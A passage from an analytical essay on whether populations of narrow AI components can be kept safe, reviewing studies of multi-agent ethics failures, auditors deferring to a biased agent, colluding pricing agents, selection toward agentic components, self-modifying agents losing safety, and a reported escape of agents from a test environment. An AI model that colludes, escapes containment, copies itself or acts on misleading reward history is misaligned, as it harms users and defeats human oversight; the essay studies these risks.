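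The gap was also large for Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly weak or absent for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so their groups were less effective than a single agent. The GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios, including the lending task, when graded against OpenAI's published specification. These results are weak evidence for P4, because a model that already behaves badly alone has little room to get worse in a group, and a group whose agents can't exchange messages hardly tests the effect of combining them.

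Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with hierarchical, flat, hub-and-spoke or random structures. Size and structure made little difference to the gap. But the structures mainly determined who could talk to whom, and none included a component with the duty and power to stop a bad proposal.

### What carries over to narrow tools

The components in this experiment are general models playing roles. The "intern" that searches the web was capable of writing the whole proposal, and the coding agents had access to files and a terminal, so the experiment can't show how a population of narrow tools, such as Drexler's translation system, would behave. It also has no archive and no rounds of selection.

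The two causes would probably affect narrow tools differently. Narrow tools would not drop a colleague from a mailing list, but only because they would have no objections to raise or receive. The loss of constraints could well be worse among them, because a tool that receives only a column of figures cannot notice that the customers are poor, as a general model working on financial projections might.

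This exposes a conflict between P3 and P4. Dividing information and authority among components, as Hyland and colleagues propose, supports P3, but it can also leave every component without the information it needs to recognise harm. If a design limits what its components know, an orchestrator, a selector or a person therefore has to have all the information, and safety then depends largely on whichever one does.

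### Reliability from separated duties

Waites (2026) gives a more hopeful account in *Artificial Organisations*, starting from how human institutions cope with unreliable people. Auditors check accounts that others prepared, and reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Waites argues that AI systems can use the same methods and enforce them more strictly, since software can prevent an agent from opening a file that a human reviewer would only have promised not to read.

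His example is a system for writing documents, the Perseverance Composition Engine. Three of its agents do most of the work:

1. The Composer writes a draft from source documents.
2. The Corroborator compares each claim with the sources. If any claim lacks support, the draft goes back to the Composer.
3. The Critic, which cannot open the sources, reads a draft that has passed and marks it out of 100. A mark below 85 also sends it back.

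The Critic works without the sources because somebody who knows that good evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it.

Waites ran 474 small writing projects through the system, and 69% were completed. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and found unsupported claims in 52% of them. In the 98 projects with a full set of marks, the Critic's mark rose by an average of 25 points, or 79%, between the first draft and the last. Projects took an average of 4.3 rounds to reach an acceptable draft, and a completed project cost about $0.29.

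One project gave the Composer the impossible task of summarising the themes of a body of literature from a search transcript that contained only titles, names and snippets. The first draft invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected it. In the second, the Composer pointed out the problem and asked for clarification. The third listed what the transcript contained, and the Critic scored it 28. In the fourth, which scored 85, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. Waites writes that nobody had instructed the system to behave this way, which is a generous reading because the Composer's instructions explicitly forbid fabrication.

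The numbers are weak evidence that the structure causes the reliability. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent working on the same projects. He used only Claude 4.5 models, a person supervised throughout, and the system drafted the paper about its own performance. He acknowledges all this and presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments.

Some of the rise in marks between first and last drafts follows from the stopping rule, because a draft leaves the loop successfully only when its mark reaches 85. Coin flips would also produce the nearly even split between supported and unsupported documents that Waites takes as a sign that the Corroborator is discriminating. Without an independent check of the verdicts, nobody knows how many fabrications got through.

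The design is still useful to compare with Shen and colleagues' groups. Both of Waites's checkers read the whole draft, so they can apply a rule about the whole. The Corroborator can also stop the draft by rejecting it, whereas an objection in the consultancy was only an email. The power to reject isn't enough by itself, since Shen and colleagues' code reviewers had it and seldom used it well. But the Corroborator also has a definite test to apply, which is whether the sources support each claim. It is much harder to devise a check for whether a lending plan is fair. Waites's results make it plausible that a suitable structure can protect a rule when somebody can state it and test it on the finished product, but they provide no evidence about rules that are harder to state.

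### When checkers stop being independent

Separating duties helps only if the checkers reach their own conclusions, and small changes can undermine their independence. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of five agents set up to choose a medical treatment. The first adds risk scores to the patient's record, and the second applies clinical guidelines and recommends the correct plan. The third plays a senior clinician with strong biases and recommends a wrong plan. The fourth checks for allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth writes the final plan.

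The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the last two agents knew nothing about the clinician's standing. When Huang and colleagues told both agents that the clinician was highly experienced, but that authorities can be wrong, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs. The guideline agent still gave the right answer each time, but the auditor and the summariser both followed the clinician.

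The third agent is faulty by design, so this is not a case of good components causing harm. It is still relevant to Drexler's proposal to make a population safer by adding critics, because one remark made two safeguards fail together every time. An auditor that works well in one arrangement may therefore not work well in another.

A second experiment used seven agents that trusted popular sources, three that verified claims more carefully, and a summariser. Nobody told the summariser to follow the majority, but in six of ten runs it ended up accepting a false news story.

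Other experiments by Huang and colleagues come closer to a pure test of P4, because every agent does what its instructions ask. Three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 per unit, and the lowest price wins the sale. Each has to maximise its own profit, and no instruction mentions cooperation. In one of five runs with plain instructions, prices rose or stayed high in a way that Huang and colleagues classify as collusion. This happened in three of five runs when the agents were given a personality that valued patience and long-term reward, and in none when they were given general advice to value long-term returns instead. The samples are too small to establish a rate, but they show that obedient sellers can produce a bad result for buyers.

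In another experiment, three agents share a queue for computing time, and there isn't enough cheap time for all of them to finish. An agent that has just completed a stage of its job may move one other agent to the front. When these moves were free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and the second couldn't finish. An $80 fee per move ended this mutual promotion early and led to fewer such failures. The designer could therefore improve the collective by changing one rule, without changing the agents.

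These agents pursue their own profit, so the results apply mainly to designs like that of Hyland and colleagues, whose components respond to incentives. The queue experiment supports their view that rules can steer such agents, and the sellers' behavior illustrates the harm that results when the rules are wrong. Drexler's services don't pursue profit, so they should be less prone to this failure unless someone gives them such a goal.

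Agents can also shift position together when their interests don't conflict. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes simulations that count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position. A tendency to conform can drive a whole population of such agents to the opposite position. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses phase diagrams, a method from statistical physics, to predict the conditions under which this happens. If such predictions hold in real systems, designers could learn in advance which combinations of conditions to avoid. Großmann also cites work in which changing the order of the agents altered a group's decision even though the models and prompts stayed the same.

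Großmann points out that none of these studies, including that of Shen and colleagues, establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Opus 4.1 working alone averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics on the proposals it did not refuse, so it had faults that a group could amplify. The experiments therefore show only that fairly well-behaved components can make a worse-behaved collective. That is still a problem for the safety case, because nobody has perfectly aligned components to build with.

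He concludes more broadly that people have to establish alignment anew at every level of organisation, since even a population that passes its tests will go on to interact with other populations, people and institutions. This seems right for systems that act directly in the world. It is less worrying for a population that hands a circuit design to an engineer, because the engineer can examine the design before anything depends on it.

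### General intelligence as a patchwork

So far the collective has failed at a task that people gave it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers a collective that becomes much more capable than anybody intended. Its hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills.

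In their example, a group of agents writes a report on a company's finances that no member could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the documents, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. With enough agents and enough ways to combine them, such a network might be able to do every task that people can.

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Common communication standards make it easier to connect agents. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better program for distributing tasks. It might not need a central coordinator if agents can find each other and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

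Tomašev and colleagues describe a picture close to Drexler's and cite him as a forerunner. But they ask what happens if a collection of services like his forms without anyone designing it or noticing what it has become.

P3, the premise that a bounded component lacks the aim and the reach for large-scale harm, can be true of every component and still provide little safety, because the components' reach adds up. Hyland and colleagues suggest splitting the office assistant's access among several agents, but this helps only while the agents don't pool that access, and a patchwork gets its abilities by pooling access.

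The argument about aims is weaker. Tomašev and colleagues, citing philosophical work on corporations, suggest that a group agent can have motivations distinct from those of its members. That may be true, but a group's ability to write a financial report does not make it want to keep writing them. Drexler's objection about merging many agents' goals into one also still applies. The patchwork hypothesis therefore gives good reason to doubt that limiting each component's reach will limit the whole, but the concern that the whole will have its own aims is more speculative.

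It remains a hypothesis without experiments to support it, and some of the evidence for it is already out of date. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than about 3 hours. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The more a single model can do, the less likely it is that general intelligence will appear first in a network of less capable ones. Networks of highly capable models would still raise the same problem, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that they may need governing too.

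A patchwork would be hard to recognise with present methods, because developers mostly evaluate one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new combinations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters with heavy traffic form within a network. They also suggest keeping agents' dealings inside controlled markets. An operator who owns every component, as Google does with AlphaEvolve's models and archive, could measure these things from its own records, but in an open network of agents from many companies, each company sees only its own part.

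Employing people in the network might not solve this. Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork that hires human experts for narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. Like the agent that made the bank's financial projections, those experts would be doing a reasonable job on one piece of a plan they could not see.

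## Whether selection favours agentic components

The experiments by Shen and colleagues involved no selection over many rounds, but a population design with an archive depends on such selection. This raises another objection to the safety case, that the selector may keep choosing more agentic components because they get better results. P2, the premise that components can stay bounded without losing the result, could then become false after a hundred rounds even if it was true when the system started.

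### The argument and its arithmetic

The objection has three premises:

1. Components differ in how agentic they are.
2. Agentic components tend to have agentic successors.
3. Agentic components score better than bounded ones, so they leave more successors.

If AI tools vary in how agentic they are, new tools inherit this trait, and more agentic tools are kept and copied more often, the agentic share of the population grows until something stops it. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's matching conditions for natural selection: traits vary, offspring inherit them, and they affect survival and reproduction. These conditions can be met without living things and without anyone wanting the outcome.

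Even a small advantage is enough. Suppose that 1% of components are agentic and that each leaves 10% more successors per round than a bounded component does. The population starts with 1 agentic component for every 99 bounded ones, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The two kinds are equally common when

> 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 rounds.

Now suppose that a screening step removes a fraction *d* of the agentic components each round. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *d*), so the agentic share falls only if

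> 1.1 × (1 − d) < 1, which means d > 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 9.1%.

The same formulas give the figures for other advantages.

| Extra successors per round | Rounds to grow from 1% to half | Fraction that screening must remove each round |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 48 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 11 | 33.3% |
| 100% | 7 | 50.0% |

If agentic components have a 10% advantage, even a screen that catches one in five of them makes their share shrink, which is fairly encouraging for designers.

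But the formula assumes that every agentic component has the same chance of being caught in every round. Suppose instead that a fifth of them have a trait the screen always detects, while the rest always pass. The screen still removes 20% in the first round but nothing after that, and the agentic share reaches half in about 51 rounds instead of 48. A screen that keeps missing the same components therefore does little to slow their spread, even if its first results look good.

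New agentic components may also keep appearing. If the screen catches 20% of them each round, but 1% of the bounded components' successors turn out to be agentic, the agentic share settles at about 7%. False alarms also raise the catch rate the screen needs. If it wrongly discards 5% of the bounded components, it has to catch more than 13.6% of the agentic ones to reduce their share.

How long 48 rounds take depends on who or what is selecting. A program search with a fast evaluator could finish them within hours, while companies that reconsider their AI suppliers every three months would need 12 years. Selection inside one system also copies different things than selection by buyers and developers does, which matters for premise 2.

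### What a population copies

AlphaEvolve's archive stores programs and their scores, but not the language model that wrote them, which a user can keep unchanged throughout the search. Later rules may be derived from a good rule for assigning jobs to machines, but that rule is a product of the search, not a component that carries it out. Premise 2 is therefore false of the model, and more rounds cannot make it more agentic.

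One partial exception is meta prompt evolution, an option that lets the model suggest instructions for later prompts. An instruction to write a long plan before editing would survive if it raised scores. Premise 2 applies much better to systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose archive holds coding agents that rewrite their own code.

Even in those systems, a designer can set some limits that the search cannot change. If the controlling software stops every component after ten minutes, no component can pass on a tendency to run for an hour. But if the search can change the time limit, and longer runs score better, the limit will tend to rise. The objection therefore applies only to limits on task, running time, resources and permissions that can differ between components and pass to their successors.

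Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to tell whether an AI system contains an evolutionary loop. They would check it for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has a way of changing them.
- Something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark or a market.
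- It can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

AlphaEvolve has three of the five properties: its programs persist, the model rewrites them, and the evaluation function selects among them. It doesn't need the other two. Rana and Singh want regulators to set measurable thresholds but do not explain how to measure the properties, so their proposal is more of a checklist.

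The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), describes today's language models as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain the models and carry improvements forward, but the models do not reproduce independently. He compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. *The Resource Frame* adds that developers select parameters, designs and training methods, and that a good idea can spread between unrelated systems through a published paper. Traits do not spread as freely between biological lineages.

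The arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to what developers do, and it can overestimate or underestimate the spread of an agentic trait. A developer who finds an unwanted trait can try to train it out of the next version, without waiting for a lineage to shrink. But an update can also introduce a trait into every component that runs on the model. The agentic share could then jump from 1% to 100% in a single step, and a screen designed for gradual growth would be far too slow.

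### When agency scores better

Premise 3 is the crux, because selection would not spread agentic components that had no advantage. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives one reason to expect an advantage. Suppose somebody asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is intelligent and could pursue the goal directly if allowed to. For almost any goal, a very good plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might just have people keep consulting the tool and following its advice.

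Some readers objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job and stop would have no reason to create something that carries on. One pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give directions to places the user didn't ask about. A good reply from the discussion was that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, as instructed, but the plan can still involve creating an agent.

The argument applies to tools that make broad plans and can include themselves as a means of carrying them out, but it has little bearing on a model whose task is to edit one block of code. Another reader raised a point closer to the selection argument by asking how anyone would stop people from repeatedly making a tool slightly more agentic when each step seems like a good idea at the time.

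Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains why each step might seem like a good idea. An agent has an economic advantage because it can act without waiting for a person to approve every move. Branwen argues that it can also become better at thinking and learning by choosing which data to examine, when to use outside software and how long to work on a question. Even people who only want good answers would then have a reason to prefer agents. His argument is especially relevant to open-ended discovery, where deciding what to look at next is a large part of the work.

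But an agentic component usually costs more to run, and the extra cost is only sometimes worth it. Suppose a short call to a model costs 1 cent and produces a useful result 2% of the time, while a long agentic run costs $1 and succeeds half the time. Checking each attempt also costs money.

| | Short call | Agentic run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.01 | $1.00 |
| Chance of a useful result | 2% | 50% |
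| Cost per useful result if a check costs $0.001 | $0.55 | $2.00 |
| Cost per useful result if a check costs $1 | $50.50 | $4.00 |

With these invented numbers, short calls are better value as long as a check costs less than about 3 cents. Above that, the agentic run is better value because it wastes fewer checks. A selector that compares results at equal total cost would therefore favour bounded tools on narrow tasks with cheap checks, and agentic components where each check needs a laboratory experiment or, as in some uses of AlphaEvolve, around 100 hours of computing.

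Premise 3 is therefore probably true for some problems and false for others. This weakens the safety case, because checking results takes a lot of resources for many of the problems where people most want open-ended discovery. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's work on quantum circuits suggests that developers see value in longer runs, but it is only weak evidence for premise 3 without comparing agents with bounded tools on the same circuits.

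### Breeders and ecosystems

Most of the published debate about selection and AI concerns whole AI systems in a market. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made an influential early argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry explains it, Hendrycks thinks AI already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because companies offer different models, new models descend from old ones, and those that fall behind drop out of the market. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by morality.

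He uses "selfish" in a broad sense that does not require a system to want anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. One of its examples is AI that helps people build more intelligent but less well understood AI.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't settle whether selection produces selfish creatures, because that depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders have made most dogs friendly by preventing aggressive ones from having puppies. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry regards today's systems as domesticated. In their joint paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could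 be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. The abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, describes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites that lived off other parasites.

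AlphaEvolve is close to a pure breeder scenario, because its user writes the criterion and its software makes every copy. An open market in which agents from many companies hire, copy and modify each other would be much closer to an ecosystem. The safety case is therefore stronger for some population designs than others, even with the same components.

Boudry agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how easily a breeder could lose control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect who is in charge, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because they have more of it. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have for decades selected chess programs for greater ability, and that the programs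 are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster.

The chess example supports selecting for ability within a narrow task, as Drexler would. It is weaker evidence about the general models that population designs increasingly use.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan. He expects breeders with different tastes to make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same direction. That seems right if their tastes differ, but if nearly all users want a system that needs less supervision, independent breeders will all select for that.

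Later users may also undo the developer's work. After a company selects for obedience, a social media platform can select for engagement, or a criminal for getting past filters. Boudry accepts this, but he blames the harm on the people who chose those traits, just as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. Assigning blame this way helps decide whom to hold responsible, but it is less useful for predicting whether the components will stay bounded, since they can become more agentic whether a careless company directs the selection or no one does.

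### The exchange of July 2026

In July, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument, "Domesticated, not feral", along with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures.

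A component that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of failing during a test of 1,000 tasks. Over a million tasks in actual use, it would fail about 100 times.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that breeders worked in the same way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved while knowing nothing about genetics. But a dog that bites without warning usually injures one person, and its owner then stops breeding from it. The method works well when failures are small enough to learn from, and is much less reassuring when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

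Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it could let a breeder scenario turn into an ecosystem. Boudry himself thinks that some AI systems will probably "go feral" one day, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

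One reader of Boudry's essay responded by citing an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had broken out of an isolated test environment. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can escape the containment that a breeder scenario depends on. But escape alone doesn't start evolution, which also requires copies that vary and pass on their differences.

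Once such copies existed, attempts to remove them could make the problem worse. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and Boudry agrees. The screen in the earlier example, which always misses the same components, has the same effect even if nothing escapes. A designer who keeps using one test for agency may therefore end up with components that pass the test, including some that are agentic in ways it doesn't measure.

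### Breeding agency on purpose

The debate between Boudry and his opponents is mostly about selfishness, but the objection to P2 requires only agency. A breeder with full control can still produce more agentic components by selecting for them. For example, a shepherd who decides every mating might breed dogs that can manage a flock without constant commands, and those dogs are more independent than lapdogs.

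The same problem affects Drexler's claim that AI development selects for usefulness. In *The Resource Frame*, he compares AI development to breeding domestic animals and argues that ordinary training doesn't reward a system for preserving itself. Developers keep what performs well on the tasks they care about. This is a good reason not to expect a drive to survive. But if users find it useful for a system to plan for several days and act without asking, selecting for usefulness also selects for agency.

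Drexler would separate the useful parts of agency from the dangerous ones. He expects people to want systems with lasting knowledge and skills, but he doesn't think those systems need a lasting self. His example is a fleet of machines that share what they learn, so the knowledge persists even when individual machines are replaced. Such sharing could perhaps provide many of the benefits of long memory without components that carry their own aims from task to task.

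Drexler acknowledges that goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour can come from reinforcement learning, from imitation of human text, or from a company that directs AI to maximise profit. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular choices that people can change. That description is accurate, but it doesn't show that people will make the safer choices when the riskier ones score better.

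Boudry argues that self-preservation and dominance must come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The arithmetic above is consistent with this, because 48 rounds is the time an existing trait takes to spread, and a new trait might take far longer to arise. But language models already imitate people who plan ahead, so selection may not have to create agentic behaviour from nothing.

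Buyers could in principle screen out agency, but they may not know which products involved it. Boudry expects customers to demand safe AI just as airline passengers insist on safety, which he says has made flying much safer in a competitive industry. Passengers hear about crashes, but a company that buys a circuit design may never learn whether bounded tools or a long-running agent produced it. In terms of the arithmetic, such customers remove close to 0% of the agentic components each round unless somebody inspects the process for them.

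Drexler worries most that selection will make AI very good at pleasing people. He points to social media, where programs that companies selected for engagement have produced addiction and polarisation while doing exactly what those companies rewarded. In a population design, this danger is greatest when the selector is a person or a model trained to imitate human approval. Even if the components remained short calls with no aims of their own, they could become steadily better at making weak results look good.

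### Experiments on agents that change themselves

Two teams have measured what happens to AI agents that learn from their own results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed in four ways: retraining their own model, building up a memory, creating or importing software tools, and reorganising their workflow. They call it "misevolution" when such changes lead to unintended harm.

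The workflow experiment is the closest to selection inside a population. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to combine calls to a language model. AFlow started with a single call that answered a coding question. Over 20 rounds, it proposed other arrangements and scored them on a set of programming problems. Shao and colleagues then tested whether the best arrangement would write harmful code on request.

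Shao and colleagues also ran a memory experiment with a coding agent. After three rounds of solving software problems, the agent had a set of strategies distilled from its past attempts. They gave it these strategies during the same safety test.

| Experiment | Harmful requests refused, before | Refused, after | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow search (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |
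| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |

These are large drops, especially for the memory agent, which had refused nearly everything. The system in the workflow experiment was already unsafe before the search began and became worse.

Selection made the system much less safe but barely more agentic. The winning workflow simply made three independent attempts at a problem, and a final step selected the best. That step tended to choose detailed answers, so given a harmful request it might choose working malicious code over a harmless simulation. The workflow had no longer-term plan or any aim that lasted beyond the question.

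Shao and colleagues also show how memory can mislead an agent. They simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. It had recently given an unjustified refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The experiment used one simulated history and only ten test questions at each stage, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

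In a larger set of 40 cases, Shao and colleagues wrote memories of past experiences themselves and gave them to seven leading models. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models took actions that had scored well in the past but harmed a user or company. Without the memories, they never did so. Telling them to treat the memories as references and not as rules reduced the figure to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the misleading memories, these results show how vulnerable the models are to them, not how often ordinary use would produce them.

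The self-training results are more worrying in one respect, because safety fell even when the model-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The experiments on software tools are harder to interpret as evolution, because the failures, though serious, mostly show that the agents were poor at security to begin with. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of imported projects that contained hidden malicious code.

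### Learning to do less, and learning to collude

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked whether good behaviour learned in training survives when later experience rewards something else. In one experiment, agents could solve maths problems by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a complex one. On a complex problem, using the tool therefore increases the expected net reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

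Han and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool appropriately, one with DPO and the other with GRPO. They then exposed the agents to simple problems over five rounds and tested them on complex ones.

| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, end | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
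| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The extra training helped at first, but after five rounds both trained versions were slightly less accurate than the original. Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping point. But accuracy fluctuated between rounds. The DPO version fell to 43.3% in the second and recovered to 52.2% in the third. Tool use fell more steadily, so the evidence is better for a gradual loss of good behaviour than for a sudden change.

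The agents learned to take fewer actions and settle for a method that requires less work, so experience made them, if anything, less agentic. An environment full of easy problems rewards shortcuts, which is consistent with the idea that selection favours agency only on tasks where the extra work improves the result.

In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, and every agent could see what the others had done and earned. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents to avoid collusion, which reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and to 35.7% with the other.

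When success needed only two or four colluders, collusion spread over three rounds. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero. These results correct the simple arithmetic, which assumes that a trait has the same advantage whether it is rare or common. With a threshold of four, if each of the other agents colludes with the same independent probability, colluding is profitable on average only when that probability is above about 36%. A colluding strategy that started at 1% would lose money and disappear.

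Designers may be able to stop agentic components from spreading just by keeping them rare if the components gain their advantage mainly by cooperating with each other, but not if each gains an advantage on its own.

"Collusion" may also sound worse than what the agents did. In the example that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agents colluded by choosing to share information, which they had good reason to do once they saw that it was rewarded. The experiment clearly shows that rewards can override a trained preference, but the preference was not always one that people would want to protect.

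Training worked better in a third experiment. Eight agents negotiated over a number, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Over six rounds, the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly acted against their assigned roles, particularly when their side was heavily outnumbered. Agents trained with DPO did so consistently less often. Han and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited protection, but this result suggests that the amount of protection depends on the task.

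### Unsafe is not the same as agentic

Shao and colleagues measured refusals, unsafe actions and successful attacks. Han and colleagues measured tool use, accuracy, collusion and departures from assigned roles. Neither team measured whether agents began to plan further ahead, act unprompted or carry aims into new tasks. Han's experiments also kept the same agents throughout, learning from a growing history, so no agent left more successors than another. These experiments are good evidence that repeated feedback can make AI systems less safe, but they do not test premise 3.

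A direct test would need a population with a known mix of short calls and long-running agents, some of whose limits could pass to their successors. Researchers would give each kind of component the same total budget, let a selector keep the best performers over perhaps 50 rounds, and record how the mix changed. They could then repeat the experiment, varying how much of the budget checks use. If the argument about checking is right, agentic components should spread when checks use a lot of the budget and decline when they use little. Researchers would also need to measure safety separately, since AFlow's search produced a much more dangerous system using only short calls.

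## What happens when the selector's measure is wrong

AFlow's search for better programming workflows made the system less safe, though no component planned this or gained from it. The selector rewarded one quality while another, which nobody was measuring, got worse. Any population design can fail this way, because its selector nearly always relies on a proxy.

Goodhart's law is usually worded "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen because people game the measure, as when a school teaches to the test, but it can also happen when nobody does. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because the measure overrates it, and in a large field both are usually true of the winner. Selecting the top scorers on an imperfect measure therefore also favors candidates that the measure overrates.

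### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Let a candidate's score be U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error in measuring it. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates has an average score of

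> √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58.

Since V and X have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, each makes up half of any given score on average:

> E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The winner's 4.58 therefore consists of about 2.29 of true value and 2.29 of luck. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives these averages:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
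|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The score overstates the winner's true value by more as the number of candidates grows. But that true value also rises, so on these assumptions the proxy remains a decent way to choose a candidate, even as it becomes a bad guide to how good that candidate is. A noisier score does worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, true value makes up a fifth of the score, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 7.2 but is worth about 1.4.

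A wrong measure can select for harm as well as produce disappointing results. Suppose each candidate has a harmful side effect that the evaluator ignores, and that this harm has a weak correlation of 0.3 with the score. If both follow normal distributions, the top score out of 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will be about 0.3 × 3.24 ≈ 1 standard deviation more harmful than a typical candidate. Out of a million, it will be about 1.5 standard deviations more harmful. The news task in Shen and colleagues' experiment had this structure, since false stories tended to attract more views. A selector that kept the most-viewed articles would have accumulated misinformation even if every component were a short call with no goals.

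### Errors with heavy tails

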